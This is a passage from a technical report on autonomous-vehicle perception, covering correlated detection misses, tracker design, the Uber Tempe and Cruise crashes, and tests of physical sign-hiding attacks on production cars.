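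False detections can also form runs. Motro and Ghosh argue that most false detections on the road come from stationary features viewed from a certain angle, and a car keeps nearly the same angle for many frames. Suppose the false detections of the red advertisement, which occur in 5% of frames, also follow a chain, and each is followed by another with probability 0.9. Three in a row then occur about 4% of the time. The sequential test described earlier accepts a sign after three detections in a row, so the designer who set its false acceptance rate at 0.1% would get at least 4%.

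A higher frame rate does little to prevent runs of misses, because doubling it does not shorten the glare. If the same chain describes the same stretch of road at 60 frames a second, a miss follows a miss with probability 0.948. Five frames at the old rate become ten at the new one, and the chance of missing all of them falls from 13.1% to 12.4%. If misses were independent, it would fall from 0.03% to 0.00001%. In this model, the 67 usable frames of the 30 mph approach are worth about five independent frames. So are the 134 frames from the faster camera, and so are the 14 frames left if the system processes only every fifth of the original 67. Skipping frames saves computing time that could be used to process a larger image, which helps with small signs. A faster camera still shortens the wait for the M-th detection once the sign is visible.

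Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, measure the spacing in metres instead. They assume high correlation when the car has moved less than a metre and little after 10 m, which would leave three or four nearly independent views of the sign between 45 m and 15 m. They acknowledge that the assumption is ad hoc, but it is a useful check on any claim of 67 independent views.

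### How long misses last in real video

Few published studies measure how many frames in a row a detector misses in ordinary driving. The largest set of measurements in this report comes from general video, where cars are the most common class but birds and dogs also appear. In *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, Mao, Yang and Dally (2019) counted the frames between an object's appearance and its first detection for 666 objects in 120 clips. The mean was 33.5 frames for the R-FCN detector and 17.8 for Faster R-CNN, or 1.1 and 0.6 seconds at 30 frames a second.

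If frames were independent, a mean delay of 33.5 frames would imply a detection rate of 3% per frame, which is hard to reconcile with R-FCN's respectable accuracy on the same videos. The misses evidently cluster just after an object appears, when it tends to be small. With another version of Faster R-CNN, Mao and colleagues measured an average delay of 13.5 frames for objects less than 40 pixels across and 6.2 frames for objects of 100 pixels or more. Their average cuts off long delays and combines several false-alarm levels, so it isn't comparable with the means above. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a stop sign is less than 40 pixels across until the car is within about 19 m.

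Most of the delays roughly fit a constant chance of detection in each frame, but the longest do not. R-FCN took more than 100 frames to detect each of the slowest 10.2% of objects, whereas a constant chance would predict delays that long for only 5.3%. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 3.6% and 0.4%. The hardest objects were blurred, mostly hidden or very low in resolution.

The two-state chain also fits this long tail poorly, because it gives every miss the same chance of ending in the next frame. In the example above, the chance of missing all 67 frames is only about 0.02%. A designer who fits one chain to all signs will underestimate how often the detector misses a sign for the whole approach. A mixture of two chains, one for good approaches and one for bad, should give a more accurate estimate.

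Motro and Ghosh give one example from KITTI, a dataset of driving recordings. A lidar-based detector misses a car for three time steps and then detects it again, probably because the car is distant and its black surface absorbs the laser light. Before the gap, the tracker's estimated probability that the car exists is 99.9%. If the tracker treats misses as independent, with a probability of 5% each, the estimate falls to 11% after three misses. If it uses a two-state chain in which failures tend to persist, the estimate is still 87.5%. Treating frames as independent therefore makes a system overestimate the probability that an object is absent, as well as the probability that one is present.

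In *PEM*, Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) took the most systematic approach. They replayed recordings from nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, through Apollo's perception software. They then compared its output with the labelled objects and fitted a separate two-state chain for each level of visibility in each zone around the car, with zones 30 degrees wide and 10 m deep. But the labels come only twice a second, so the fitted chains cannot show misses shorter than half a second. A persistence figure is also hard to interpret without its time step. In the example chain, the probability that a miss follows a miss is 0.9 from one frame to the next but 0.31 at half-second spacing, not far above the 0.2 of independent frames.

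### Why the length matters more than the rate

An earlier simulation by Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the overall detection rate and the length of misses separately. A simulated car running Apollo followed another vehicle towards a red light. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%. The length of the misses had a much larger effect, and when they were short enough, the car could avoid a collision even at a low detection rate. The chains were invented for the test, with average durations of up to 10 seconds, so the experiment shows the effect of long misses but not how common they are.

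Detection gaps of less than a second can be enough to cause a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports highway tests in which the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and collisions followed in 27.3% of test runs. When the vehicle reappeared, the controller treated it as new and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average. At 30 frames a second, more than a quarter of the sequences of consecutive misses in the example chain last longer than 0.4 seconds.

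*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a similar limit in a case where a stopped car blocks the road. The tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. With a miss rate of 20%, 14 misses in a row would happen about once in six billion tries if frames were independent. In the example chain, their probability is 5%.

### Estimating the correlation from a test drive

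The data for each sign is a list with a 1 or 0 for every frame in which the sign was in view, showing whether it was detected. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) lists questions for testers to settle: how long a match between detection and object lasts, whether a single missed frame counts, and how to treat processing delays and the ends of tracks. To measure run lengths, testers must keep single misses in the list, along with the misses before the first detection, which often form the longest runs. The labels should be at the camera's full frame rate.

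The chain's two probabilities come from counting pairs of neighbouring frames. The probability that a miss follows a miss is the number of miss–miss pairs divided by the number of pairs that begin with a miss. The probability that a miss follows a detection is the number of detection–miss pairs divided by the number of pairs that begin with a detection. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the correlation between neighbouring frames, which is 0.9 − 0.025 = 0.875 in the example.

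A test report may already contain enough to work this out. The fragment error in *On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (2016) is the share of neighbouring frames between which an object changes from found to missed or back. If F is that share and m the overall miss rate,

correlation between neighbouring frames = 1 − F / (2 × m × (1 − m))

The example chain has F = 0.04, while independent frames with the same miss rate would have F = 0.32. A low fragment error does not by itself show that a detector is good, because an object that the detector never finds has a fragment error of zero.

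For the ρ in the effective-number formula, compare whole approaches. Calculate the share of missed frames for each one, and let s be the standard deviation of these shares. Then

effective number of frames = m × (1 − m) / s²

and ρ = (n / effective number − 1) / (n − 1), where n is the number of frames per approach. Say that 50 approaches of 30 frames have a mean miss rate of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.23. The 30 frames are then worth three, and ρ is 0.31. Independent frames would have given a standard deviation of only 0.07.

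These calculations should be done separately for each range of distance and each type of weather. If a detector misses every sign beyond 30 m and finds every sign within it, pooling the frames produces a high correlation between neighbours that is due entirely to the signs' size in the image. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out a safety argument for perception software, uses a different expression for each condition to relate single-frame errors to dangerous sequences, because rain can change how errors follow one another. A ρ measured on dry days may therefore be far too low for rainy days.

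The results should include the lengths of the runs of misses, in seconds and metres, and the longest run for each approach. If the chain fits, a plot of how many runs exceed each length should fall by the same factor with each added frame. If the tail flattens out, some signs are being missed for a lasting reason, and their clips are worth watching one by one.

### Where independent evidence can come from

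A source of evidence that does not share the cause of the misses can do more than extra frames. How much more depends on how its errors correlate with those of the first source. If two sources each miss a share m of objects, both miss together with probability

m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is now the correlation between the sources. With m = 0.2 this is 4% if they are independent and 13.6% at ρ = 0.6.

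A second network running on the same images is the cheapest addition and probably the least independent. Gottschalk and colleagues trained networks with different data, architectures and starting weights, and found that the errors of even the most diverse ones correlated at close to 0.60. Special training could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. These were small image-classification tasks, so 0.60 is not an estimate for road signs, but the result shows that separately trained networks can still make correlated errors. When the networks received different views of the same object, the correlation fell further, but not far enough for the errors to be independent.

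A second camera has its own lens, so mud on one need not affect the other. If it has a longer focal length, distant signs also appear larger in its images. But dirt on a shared windscreen can affect both cameras, and so can low sun, fog or a branch in front of the sign if both face forward. If both feed the same network, gaps in its training can also affect detection from both.

**Another sensor.** *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) relies on approximate independence between sensors to reduce the test driving needed from more than a billion hours. It argues that bad weather affects cameras, while metal objects interfere with radar. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report objects that aren't there. This is physically plausible, and *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) agrees that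 independence holds reasonably well when the sun blinds a camera but the radar keeps working. Independence fails for software faults, such as a frozen or late frame, and for calibration faults, where every sensor appears to work but the positions no longer line up.

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) warns that a single model of the surroundings built from camera, radar and lidar together may need all three to work, so mud on the camera can disable it. The paper recommends separate channels, each able to drive the car if the other fails. This helps with detecting pedestrians and vehicles, but not signs.

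For signs, a stored map is the source least likely to share the camera's errors, because glare, dirt and a sign's small size do not affect it. But the map can be wrong because a sign is new, roadworks have changed the road, or the original survey was mistaken. These errors are perfectly correlated over frames, and every car with the same map has them. The car must also know its position to use the map, and if it works that out from the same camera, a blinded camera can make the map evidence unreliable too. When the map shows a stop sign that the camera has not found, the safer response is to slow down and keep looking, since the map may be out of date, but low sun may also have made the camera miss the sign in every frame.

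Testers can check any of these pairings with the lists they already have. They count how often both sources miss the same sign on the same approach and compare that rate with the product of the two separate miss rates. The comparison needs to include approaches in bad conditions, because two sources that rarely fail on a clear day may still fail together in fog.

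## Tracking an object through missed detections

The tracker that groups detections by object for voting can also follow an object through frames where the detector misses it. It keeps a record of each object, called a track, with the object's estimated position, speed and class. When a detection is missing, the tracker calculates where the object should be by now, passes that estimate to the planner and checks for a new detection near that position in the next frame.

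### One cycle of a tracker

Bewley, Ge and colleagues (2016), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking*, describe SORT, a pedestrian tracker that contains little beyond the basic cycle. It is still a common starting point. *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025) reviews five trackers and treats SORT as the foundation of them all. For each new frame, SORT

1. predicts where the box around each tracked object should be, assuming that the box goes on moving and growing at the same rate as before
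2. compares the predicted boxes with the detector's new boxes and pairs them up
3. corrects each paired track with its new box, and leaves each unpaired track at its predicted position
4. starts a new track for every box that fits no existing track, with a speed of zero and a large uncertainty about that speed
5. deletes every track that has gone too many frames without a match.

A new track stays on probation until it has gathered enough detections, which keeps brief false detections out of the results.

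The pairing in step 2 depends on how much two boxes overlap:

overlap = area covered by both boxes / area covered by at least one of them

Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. SORT rejects any pair below a set minimum and chooses the pairs with the Hungarian method, which maximizes their total overlap. Using the total matters when objects are close together. Suppose two pedestrians, A and B, walk side by side and the camera turns slightly, which shifts both new boxes to the left. Track A overlaps the right-hand box by 0.7 and the left-hand box by 0.6, while track B overlaps them by 0.6 and 0.2. Taking the best single pair first would give A the right-hand box, which belongs to B. B would be left with an overlap of 0.2, below a typical minimum of 0.3, and would count as missed. The Hungarian method pairs both tracks correctly because the correct pairs have a total overlap of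 1.2, compared with 0.9 for the wrong ones.

Overlap is less reliable for matching small boxes. If the car's nose dips by one degree on a bump, the image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels shifts by 17 pixels, the full width of a stop sign at 45 m. The sign's new box then no longer overlaps the predicted one. SORT would count a miss and start a second track for the same sign, because its motion model ignores camera movement. A tracker for distant signs has to correct for the car's pitching and turning, or search a wider area around small boxes.

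### Three frames with the middle detection missing

SORT makes its predictions with a Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. The filter stores an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. In a simplified one-dimensional example, it tracks a pedestrian crossing the road by estimating only the horizontal position x of the box's centre, in pixels, and its speed v, in pixels per frame. It also stores the variance A of the position, the variance C of the speed, and their covariance B, which describes how errors in the two vary together.

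The prediction for the next frame, marked with a minus sign, is

- x⁻ = x + v
- v⁻ = v
- A⁻ = A + 2B + C
- B⁻ = B + C
- C⁻ = C + τ²

Here τ² is the process noise, which allows for the pedestrian speeding up or slowing down. If the detector then reports a box at position z, the filter corrects the prediction:

- K = A⁻ / (A⁻ + σ²) and L = B⁻ / (A⁻ + σ²)
- x = x⁻ + K × (z − x⁻)
- v = v⁻ + L × (z − x⁻)
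- A = (1 − K) × A⁻, B = (1 − K) × B⁻ and C = C⁻ − L × B⁻

The measurement noise σ² is the variance of the detector's position errors. The gain K is the share of the gap between prediction and detection that the filter closes. If there is no detection, the filter skips the correction and keeps the predicted values.

Let the pedestrian start at x = 100 with v = 4, and let A = 2, B = 1, C = 1, σ² = 4 and τ² = 0.25. The detector finds her at 105 in the first frame, misses her in the second and finds her at 114 in the third.

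| Frame | Predicted position | Standard deviation of prediction | Detection | Gain K | Final position | Final speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104.0 | 2.2 | 105 | 0.56 | 104.6 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 108.8 | 2.2 | missed | none | 108.8 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 113.0 | 3.0 | 114 | 0.70 | 113.7 | 4.4 |

The prediction for the third frame is only one pixel off, so the new box matches easily and the track continues. But the filter's uncertainty has grown over two frames without a correction, so it moves its estimate 70% of the way from the prediction to the new detection. It would have moved 53% of the way if the detector had also found her in the second frame.

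### Dividing the weight between prediction and detection

The designer sets the balance mainly through σ². In the first frame of the example, the gain would be 0.83 with σ² = 1 and 0.20 with σ² = 20. If the detector reported a box 10 pixels too far to the right, the estimated position would shift by 8.3 pixels with σ² = 1 and by 2 pixels with σ² = 20. The estimated speed would also change, by 3.3 and 0.8 pixels per frame respectively. An error in speed does more damage when misses follow, because the track drifts further off with each frame. With σ² = 1, ten missed frames would add another 33 pixels of error.

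With a high setting, though, when a pedestrian stops suddenly, the filter treats the first boxes that show the stop as noise, and the track keeps moving for several frames after she stops. Only the ratios between σ², τ² and the starting variances matter, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves every gain unchanged.

*Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) reports that developers tune the measurement noise to their detector's performance, usually between 0.01 and 10. It also shows that a few deliberately misplaced boxes can pull a track away from its object, and the number needed depends on the noise setting. Ordinary errors can have a similar effect if they persist. The filter assumes that position errors are independent from frame to frame, so if a shadow shifts ten boxes in the same direction, the filter assigns increasing certainty to the wrong position.

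### How many detections to create a track

Jia and colleagues describe two thresholds for creating and keeping tracks. The hit count H is the number of frames in which the detector must find an object before the tracker creates a track. The reserved age R is the number of frames for which the tracker keeps a track without a matching detection. They cite a 2018 recommendation by Zhu and colleagues to set H to 0.2 seconds' worth of frames and R to 2 seconds' worth, which at 30 frames a second gives H = 6 and R = 60. They add that systems on real roads usually set both lower.

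In this scheme the H detections must be consecutive, so a single miss sends the count back to zero. If the frames are independent and the detector finds the object in a share p of them, the average wait is

frames = (1 − p^H) / ((1 − p) × p^H)

| Per-frame detection rate | H = 2 | H = 3 | H = 6 | Distance at 30 mph, H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 7.2 | 3 m |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 14 | 6 m |
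| 0.5 | 6 | 14 | 126 | 56 m |
| 0.4 | 8.8 | 24 | 405 | 181 m |

Waiting 14 frames takes about half a second, and waiting 126 frames takes 4.2 seconds. In 4.2 seconds, the car travels farther than the maximum distance at which a good detector can find a stop sign. Even with 67 usable frames, a sign with a detection rate of 0.5 would get a track in time on only about 40% of approaches.

The tracker can confirm an object much sooner if the hits don't have to be consecutive. If it requires six detections among the last 15 frames, the average wait falls to 7.5 frames at a detection rate of 0.8 and to a little over 12 at a rate of 0.5. In the earlier example, where the car has only 11 usable frames and the detector finds the sign in 80% of them, the detector gets six consecutive hits in time on 52% of approaches, but six hits in any order on 99%.

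Requiring consecutive detections gives better protection against scattered false detections. If the detector reports a red advertisement as a sign in 5% of frames, the probability of six false detections in a row is about 1 in 60 million, compared with about 1 in 19,000 for six out of 15. Neither figure holds when false detections come in runs. In the two-state chain used earlier for the advertisement, the probability that six given consecutive frames all contain false detections is 3%. Requiring an unbroken run therefore does little to exclude persistent false detections, and mainly makes it harder to confirm real objects that the detector misses intermittently.

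Clustering also changes the waits for real objects. In the earlier chain with a 20% miss rate, six consecutive hits take just under 10 frames on average instead of 14, because detections also come in long runs. The wait varies widely, though, and is much longer for an object that comes into range during a run of misses. A designer should therefore calculate the delay from recorded sequences of hits and misses, not from the detection rate alone.

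### How long to keep a track without detections

A small R makes the tracker drop objects that are still there. Under the same chain, 66% of runs of misses last at least five frames, so a tracker with R = 5 would lose the object in that share of runs. With R = 60, it would lose the object in only 0.2%. A large H makes each loss last longer. If the detector misses a car for ten frames, a tracker with R = 5 deletes it after the fifth, and with H = 6 the planner has no record of the car for at least another 11 frames.

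SORT itself uses R = 1. Bewley and colleagues chose this value because constant speed is a poor model of how pedestrians move, and because their aim was to follow objects from one frame to the next rather than recognize them after an absence. An object that reappears gets a new identity. This happened 1,001 times on the test videos, more often than with any of the four other online trackers compared. Each time, the object has to go through a new probation period, and its speed estimate starts again from zero.

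The drawback of a long R is that objects stay on record after they have gone. When the car ahead turns into a side street, a tracker with R = 60 continues to report it on the road for another two seconds, and the planner may brake for a car that is no longer there. A false object that has passed the hit count lasts just as long. Two seconds of hard braking at 6 m/s² would slow a car from 30 mph to about 3 mph.

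A long R also means that the tracker can keep a record of an object when it can barely predict where the object is. In the pedestrian example, the standard deviation of the predicted position is 6 pixels after five missed frames, 22 after 15, 54 after 30 and 143 after 60.

An approaching sign also violates the assumption of constant speed in the image, because it moves and grows faster as it gets closer. For example, a car travelling at 30 mph might lose detections of a sign that is 30 m ahead, 3 m to the side of the camera and 1 m above it. After half a second, the predicted box still overlaps the true one by 0.58. After a full second, the overlap is 0.03 and the next detection won't match, even though the tracker may hold the track for another second. Tracking in metres on the road avoids this, because the sign is stationary and only the car moves.

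R need not be the same for every object. A fixed frame count ignores how far an object could have moved and why its detections are missing. A parked car or a sign can't have gone far, while a pedestrian at the kerb can be in the lane a second later. If a lorry is blocking the view, a missed detection is no sign that the object has left, but if the road is in clear view and looks empty, the miss is good evidence that it has.

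### A running probability that the object exists

Some trackers replace both counts with a single number, the probability e that the object exists. Before each frame, the tracker lowers e slightly to allow for the object leaving, for example by multiplying it by 0.99. It then updates the result, e⁻, with Bayes' rule, using the detection rate p and the false detection rate q:

- after a detection, e = p × e⁻ / (p × e⁻ + q × (1 − e⁻))
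- after a miss, e = (1 − p) × e⁻ / ((1 − p) × e⁻ + (1 − q) × (1 − e⁻))

With p = 0.8, q = 0.05 and a starting value of 10%, three detections followed by four misses give this sequence:

| Frame | Result | Probability that the object exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | detected | 64% |
| 2 | detected | 97% |
| 3 | detected | 99.7% |
| 4 | missed | 94% |
| 5 | missed | 74% |
| 6 | missed | 37% |
| 7 | missed | 11% |

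If the system creates a track at 95% and deletes it at 5%, this object gets its track at the second detection and loses it at the fifth miss in a row. Apart from the factor of 0.99, this calculation is equivalent to the sequential test in the earlier section. With these numbers, the factor keeps the probability from rising above 99.94%, so a car that the detector has found in every frame for five minutes also loses its track at the fifth miss in a row.

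The main advantage over H and R is that p can change with the situation, as in the sequential test. For an object behind a lorry, where p is close to zero, a miss has almost no effect on the probability. The planner can also respond in stages, for example by easing off the accelerator at 60% and braking at 95%. However, the method needs realistic values for p and q. Its formulas also treat frames as independent, so the probability falls too fast when misses persist, as in Motro and Ghosh's example.

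### What newer trackers change

The best-known successors to SORT keep the filter and the matching step but use more of the available information. *GenTrack3* (2026) still cites three of them as earlier work.

ByteTrack (Zhang et al., 2022) uses low-confidence detections, which most systems discard even though a half-hidden or blurred object often still produces one. It first matches its tracks to the confident detections, then tries to match the remaining tracks to the weak ones. A weak detection can therefore extend a track but can't start one, so new tracks take as long to create as before. Suppose the detector finds a sign confidently in 50% of frames and at least weakly in 85%. If frames were independent, using the weak detections would cut the chance of five frames in a row with no match from 3% to less than 0.01%. The method doesn't help when glare hides the object completely, and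 a weak false detection in the right place can extend a track after its object has gone.

DeepSORT, by Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), also matches objects by appearance. A neural network turns the picture inside each box into a list of numbers, which should be similar for two pictures of the same object. The tracker can then recognize a pedestrian who comes out from behind a van well away from the predicted position. This makes a long R more useful, because the tracker no longer relies on position alone to match a returning object to its track. Appearance should help less with traffic signs, because the two stop signs on either side of a road look the same and a distant sign has few pixels to compare.

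OC-SORT, by Cao and colleagues (2023), corrects the drift in an object's predicted position during a gap in detections. When the object reappears, the tracker estimates its positions in the missed frames along a path between the last detection and the new one, then recalculates its speed from that path. The correction comes only after the object reappears, so the planner still has to rely on the drifting prediction during the gap.

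### Tempe, 2018: a history lost with every change of class

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the system recorded as the car approached her at about 45 mph. The radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system kept tracking her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

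| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and unknown object, alternating | stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's path |
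| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Every time the system changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. With only one position to go on, it usually predicted that she would stay where she was, even though the recorded positions showed her moving steadily towards the car's lane.

Besides losing an object's history, the system also relied on a goal that it assumed from the object's class. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before the impact, the class had stayed the same long enough for the system to use some history, but it still predicted that the pedestrian would travel along the next lane. The NTSB also found that the design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The system would therefore have predicted a misclassified object's path poorly even with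 its full history, unless the measured sideways movement outweighed the assumed goal.

The system recognized the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to stop within its braking limit. Braking from 45 mph at its maximum of 7 m/s² takes about 29 m, a distance the car covers in 1.4 seconds at that speed, and this doesn't count the time the brakes take to build up. The system then delayed braking for another second to check that the hazard was real, because Uber was concerned about false alarms. This delay serves the same purpose as a hit count, and the car travelled about 19 m during it. The operator, who was meant to intervene, was looking down for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named Uber's risk assessment, its oversight of operators and its safety culture among the contributing factors.

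After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes, and removed the one-second delay. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. The company reported that the software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was Uber's own simulation, and the new version contained other changes, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. An early and correct classification would have avoided most of the resets even without that history.

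A tracker can avoid the Tempe fault by storing motion and class separately. The filter estimates position and speed regardless of class, and a vote or a running probability over the labels of recent frames determines the class. The matching step must also allow a track to accept a box with a different label, or a changed label will look like one object vanishing and another appearing.

### San Francisco, 2023: a track in the wrong place

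In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise (2024) published a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy it had hired, with many details of the perception software blacked out.

The Cruise car detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian correctly before the first collision, but its classification and tracking became intermittent within a second afterward. It last classified her correctly 0.3 seconds before hitting her. The car braked only a quarter of a second before impact, in response to occupied space ahead rather than a tracked person.

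The tracking error had its most serious effect after the impact. The car used the latest track to work out where it had been hit. The lidar sensors used for this detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the track placed her beside the car when she was in front of it. The system therefore registered a side collision, which made it pull over, instead of a frontal one, after which it would have stayed put. Exponent concluded that the inaccurate track contributed to this error but the intermittent classification did not, because the collision software treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. A map error also contributed, because the car did not register that it was already in the outermost lane.

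Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, is more critical of the tracking. He notes that the system first dropped the pedestrian's track 2.0 seconds before the impact, and argues that it should not "forget" a person another vehicle has just hit a few feet away. Exponent thought the car might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the first collision, but Koopman points to Exponent's calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, when she landed in the lane, would have prevented it.

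A longer reserved age would not have been enough to keep track of the pedestrian. A car had hit her at more than 20 mph, but a filter that assumes constant speed would have predicted her position as if she had kept walking, so the track would have been in the wrong place. The track might also have expired too soon. The self-driving car began to pull over 1.8 seconds after it struck her and 2.1 seconds after it last classified her correctly, so a track with a reserved age of two seconds would just have expired. Koopman argues that the car had enough recent information to suggest that it had struck a pedestrian and lost track of her, and that it should have needed at least a remote operator's approval before it moved again.

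## Remembering a sign until the car has passed it

Keeping a track for two seconds without a detection covers a short gap on an open road, but not a wait in a queue. A car that has detected a stop sign may wait behind a lorry for half a minute without seeing the sign, and it must still stop at the line. Raising R to cover such waits would also keep the track of every lost pedestrian and vehicle for just as long. Because a sign doesn't move, the system can use spatial memorization, which means recording the sign's position and keeping that record until the car has passed it.

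### Storing a position instead of a timer

In a simple version, the system first works out where the sign is relative to the car. The pinhole model gives the distance ahead, x, from the sign's width in the image. The distance to the left, y, is x times the sign's offset from the image centre in pixels, divided by the focal length. Sensors in the car then report how far it has driven, s, and through what angle it has turned to the left, ψ, and the system updates the position:

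- x′ = (x − s) × cos ψ + y × sin ψ
- y′ = y × cos ψ − (x − s) × sin ψ

The car has passed the sign once x′ is below zero. While the car stands still, s and ψ are zero, so the sign's position stays the same however long the car waits.

The first estimate of the sign's position is rough. At 45 m, where the sign is 17 pixels wide, an error of one pixel in its width shifts the calculated distance by about 2.7 m. At 15 m, the same error shifts it by 0.3 m. Later detections should therefore keep correcting the stored position.

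Storing the sign's position is also useful because a new speed limit applies only from the sign onwards. Wang and colleagues (2024) found that all three cars they tested with speed limit signs displayed the new limit only when halfway past the sign. By then the sign has normally left the forward camera's view, so the system must have stored it.

### Three cars that kept a sign for a minute

The four cars in this study, labeled C1 to C4, were from model years 2023 and 2024. Wang and colleagues say only that they are four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. C1 recognizes stop signs, C3 and C4 recognize speed limit signs, and C2 recognizes both.

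To test the memory, the researchers parked each car and showed a sign at the roadside for 1 or 3 seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. They checked whether the display went out there for a stop sign and came on there for a speed limit. They ran each condition three times.

C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory for the full 60 seconds, even when it had been visible for only one second. C1 lost it in all 18 trials. Wang and colleagues contrast the 60 seconds with object trackers, which typically keep an undetected object for less than 3 seconds.

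The displays changed where the sign had been, which is good evidence that the three systems store the sign's position but weaker evidence that elapsed time has no effect. The cars stood still throughout the wait, so a timer that pauses when the car stops would have given the same results. C1 may also have a memory shorter than 20 seconds, which was the shortest wait in the test.

### Thirty attempts to hide a sign

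Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks against the same four cars on the roof of a parking structure. On sunny afternoons, they drove each car towards an altered sign from about 50 m away at 5 mph, the speed limit there. They used three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, that had already transferred between models in physical tests. For each attack, they designed patterns for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign using two public detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN.

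Testing two sign types on C2 and one on each of the other cars made 30 combinations, each run three times. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it, which is when the driver needed the information. Without an attack, the cars displayed every sign correctly.

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) succeeded in all three runs, and the other 28 failed in every run. Transfer success rates in the original papers averaged 51.6%. Both successes hid the stop sign from C2, one using RP2 designed on Faster R-CNN and the other using SIB designed on YOLO v5. RP2 succeeded even though it had the lowest transfer rate in its original paper, 18.9%. The low overall rate therefore understates the risk for drivers of C2.

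The 6.67% is also a system-level rate, while research on these attacks generally reports frame-level rates. In the road test, the car had about 13 seconds to find the sign over the last 30 m, or about 400 frames at 30 frames per second. An attack that hides the sign in half of those frames could easily fail on every approach.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample. An attack that succeeds on half of all approaches would fail all three runs one time in eight. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results generalize to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car sold by five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four of those brands.

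### Whether memory explains the low rate

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason for the low success rate, but the results for individual cars don't support this. Their argument is sensible, since a hiding attack has to work almost continuously if one second of detection anywhere on the approach is enough to store the sign.

| Car | Kept signs for 60 seconds | Successful hiding attacks |
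|---|---|---|
| C1 | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | yes | 2 of 12 |
| C3 | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | yes | 0 of 6 |

All six attacks on C1 failed, and both successful attacks were against a car that memorizes signs. If memory were the main protection, C1 should have been the easiest car to fool. If each attack on C1 had a 51.6% chance of success, the chance of all six failing would have been only about 1%. Something other than a long memory must therefore have protected C1, perhaps a detector that is less sensitive to patterns designed on other models.

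The scoring may also have helped C1. If any display of the stop sign before the car passed it counted as recognition, C1 needed to detect the sign in only a short run of frames during the approach. The scoring rule would then have the same effect as remembering the sign, even if the car had no memory.

Memory may still contribute in C2, C3 and C4. However, these cars differ from C1 in more than their memory, and C1 is the only car of its kind in the test. Separating the causes would require testing the same detector with its memory on and off.

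### Every segment for hiding, one for appearing

The effect of memory on the two kinds of attack is easier to establish by calculation. Let t be the shortest time in which the system can memorize a sign, v the car's speed and d the distance from which the detector can find an unaltered sign. The car's approach to the sign then divides into m = d / (v × t) segments, and the system has one chance to memorize the sign in each.

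A hiding attack must succeed in every segment, because a single failure puts the sign into memory. If h₁ to hₘ are its chances of success in the individual segments, and the segments are independent, then

chance of hiding the sign = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every segment. With chances of success a₁ to aₘ,

chance of making a sign appear = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

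Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two segments. If an attack succeeds in 0% of the frames in one segment and 100% in the other, its average success rate is 50%, but a hiding attack would fail on every approach and an appearing attack would always succeed. With five segments at 50% each, a hiding attack would succeed on 3.1% of approaches and an appearing attack on 96.9%.

If both attacks have the same success rate per segment, hiding is never easier than the other attack, because hiding must succeed in every segment and the other needs to succeed in only one. For a given number of segments, the gap between their overall success rates is widest when the segment rate is 50% and disappears as that rate approaches 0% or 100%.

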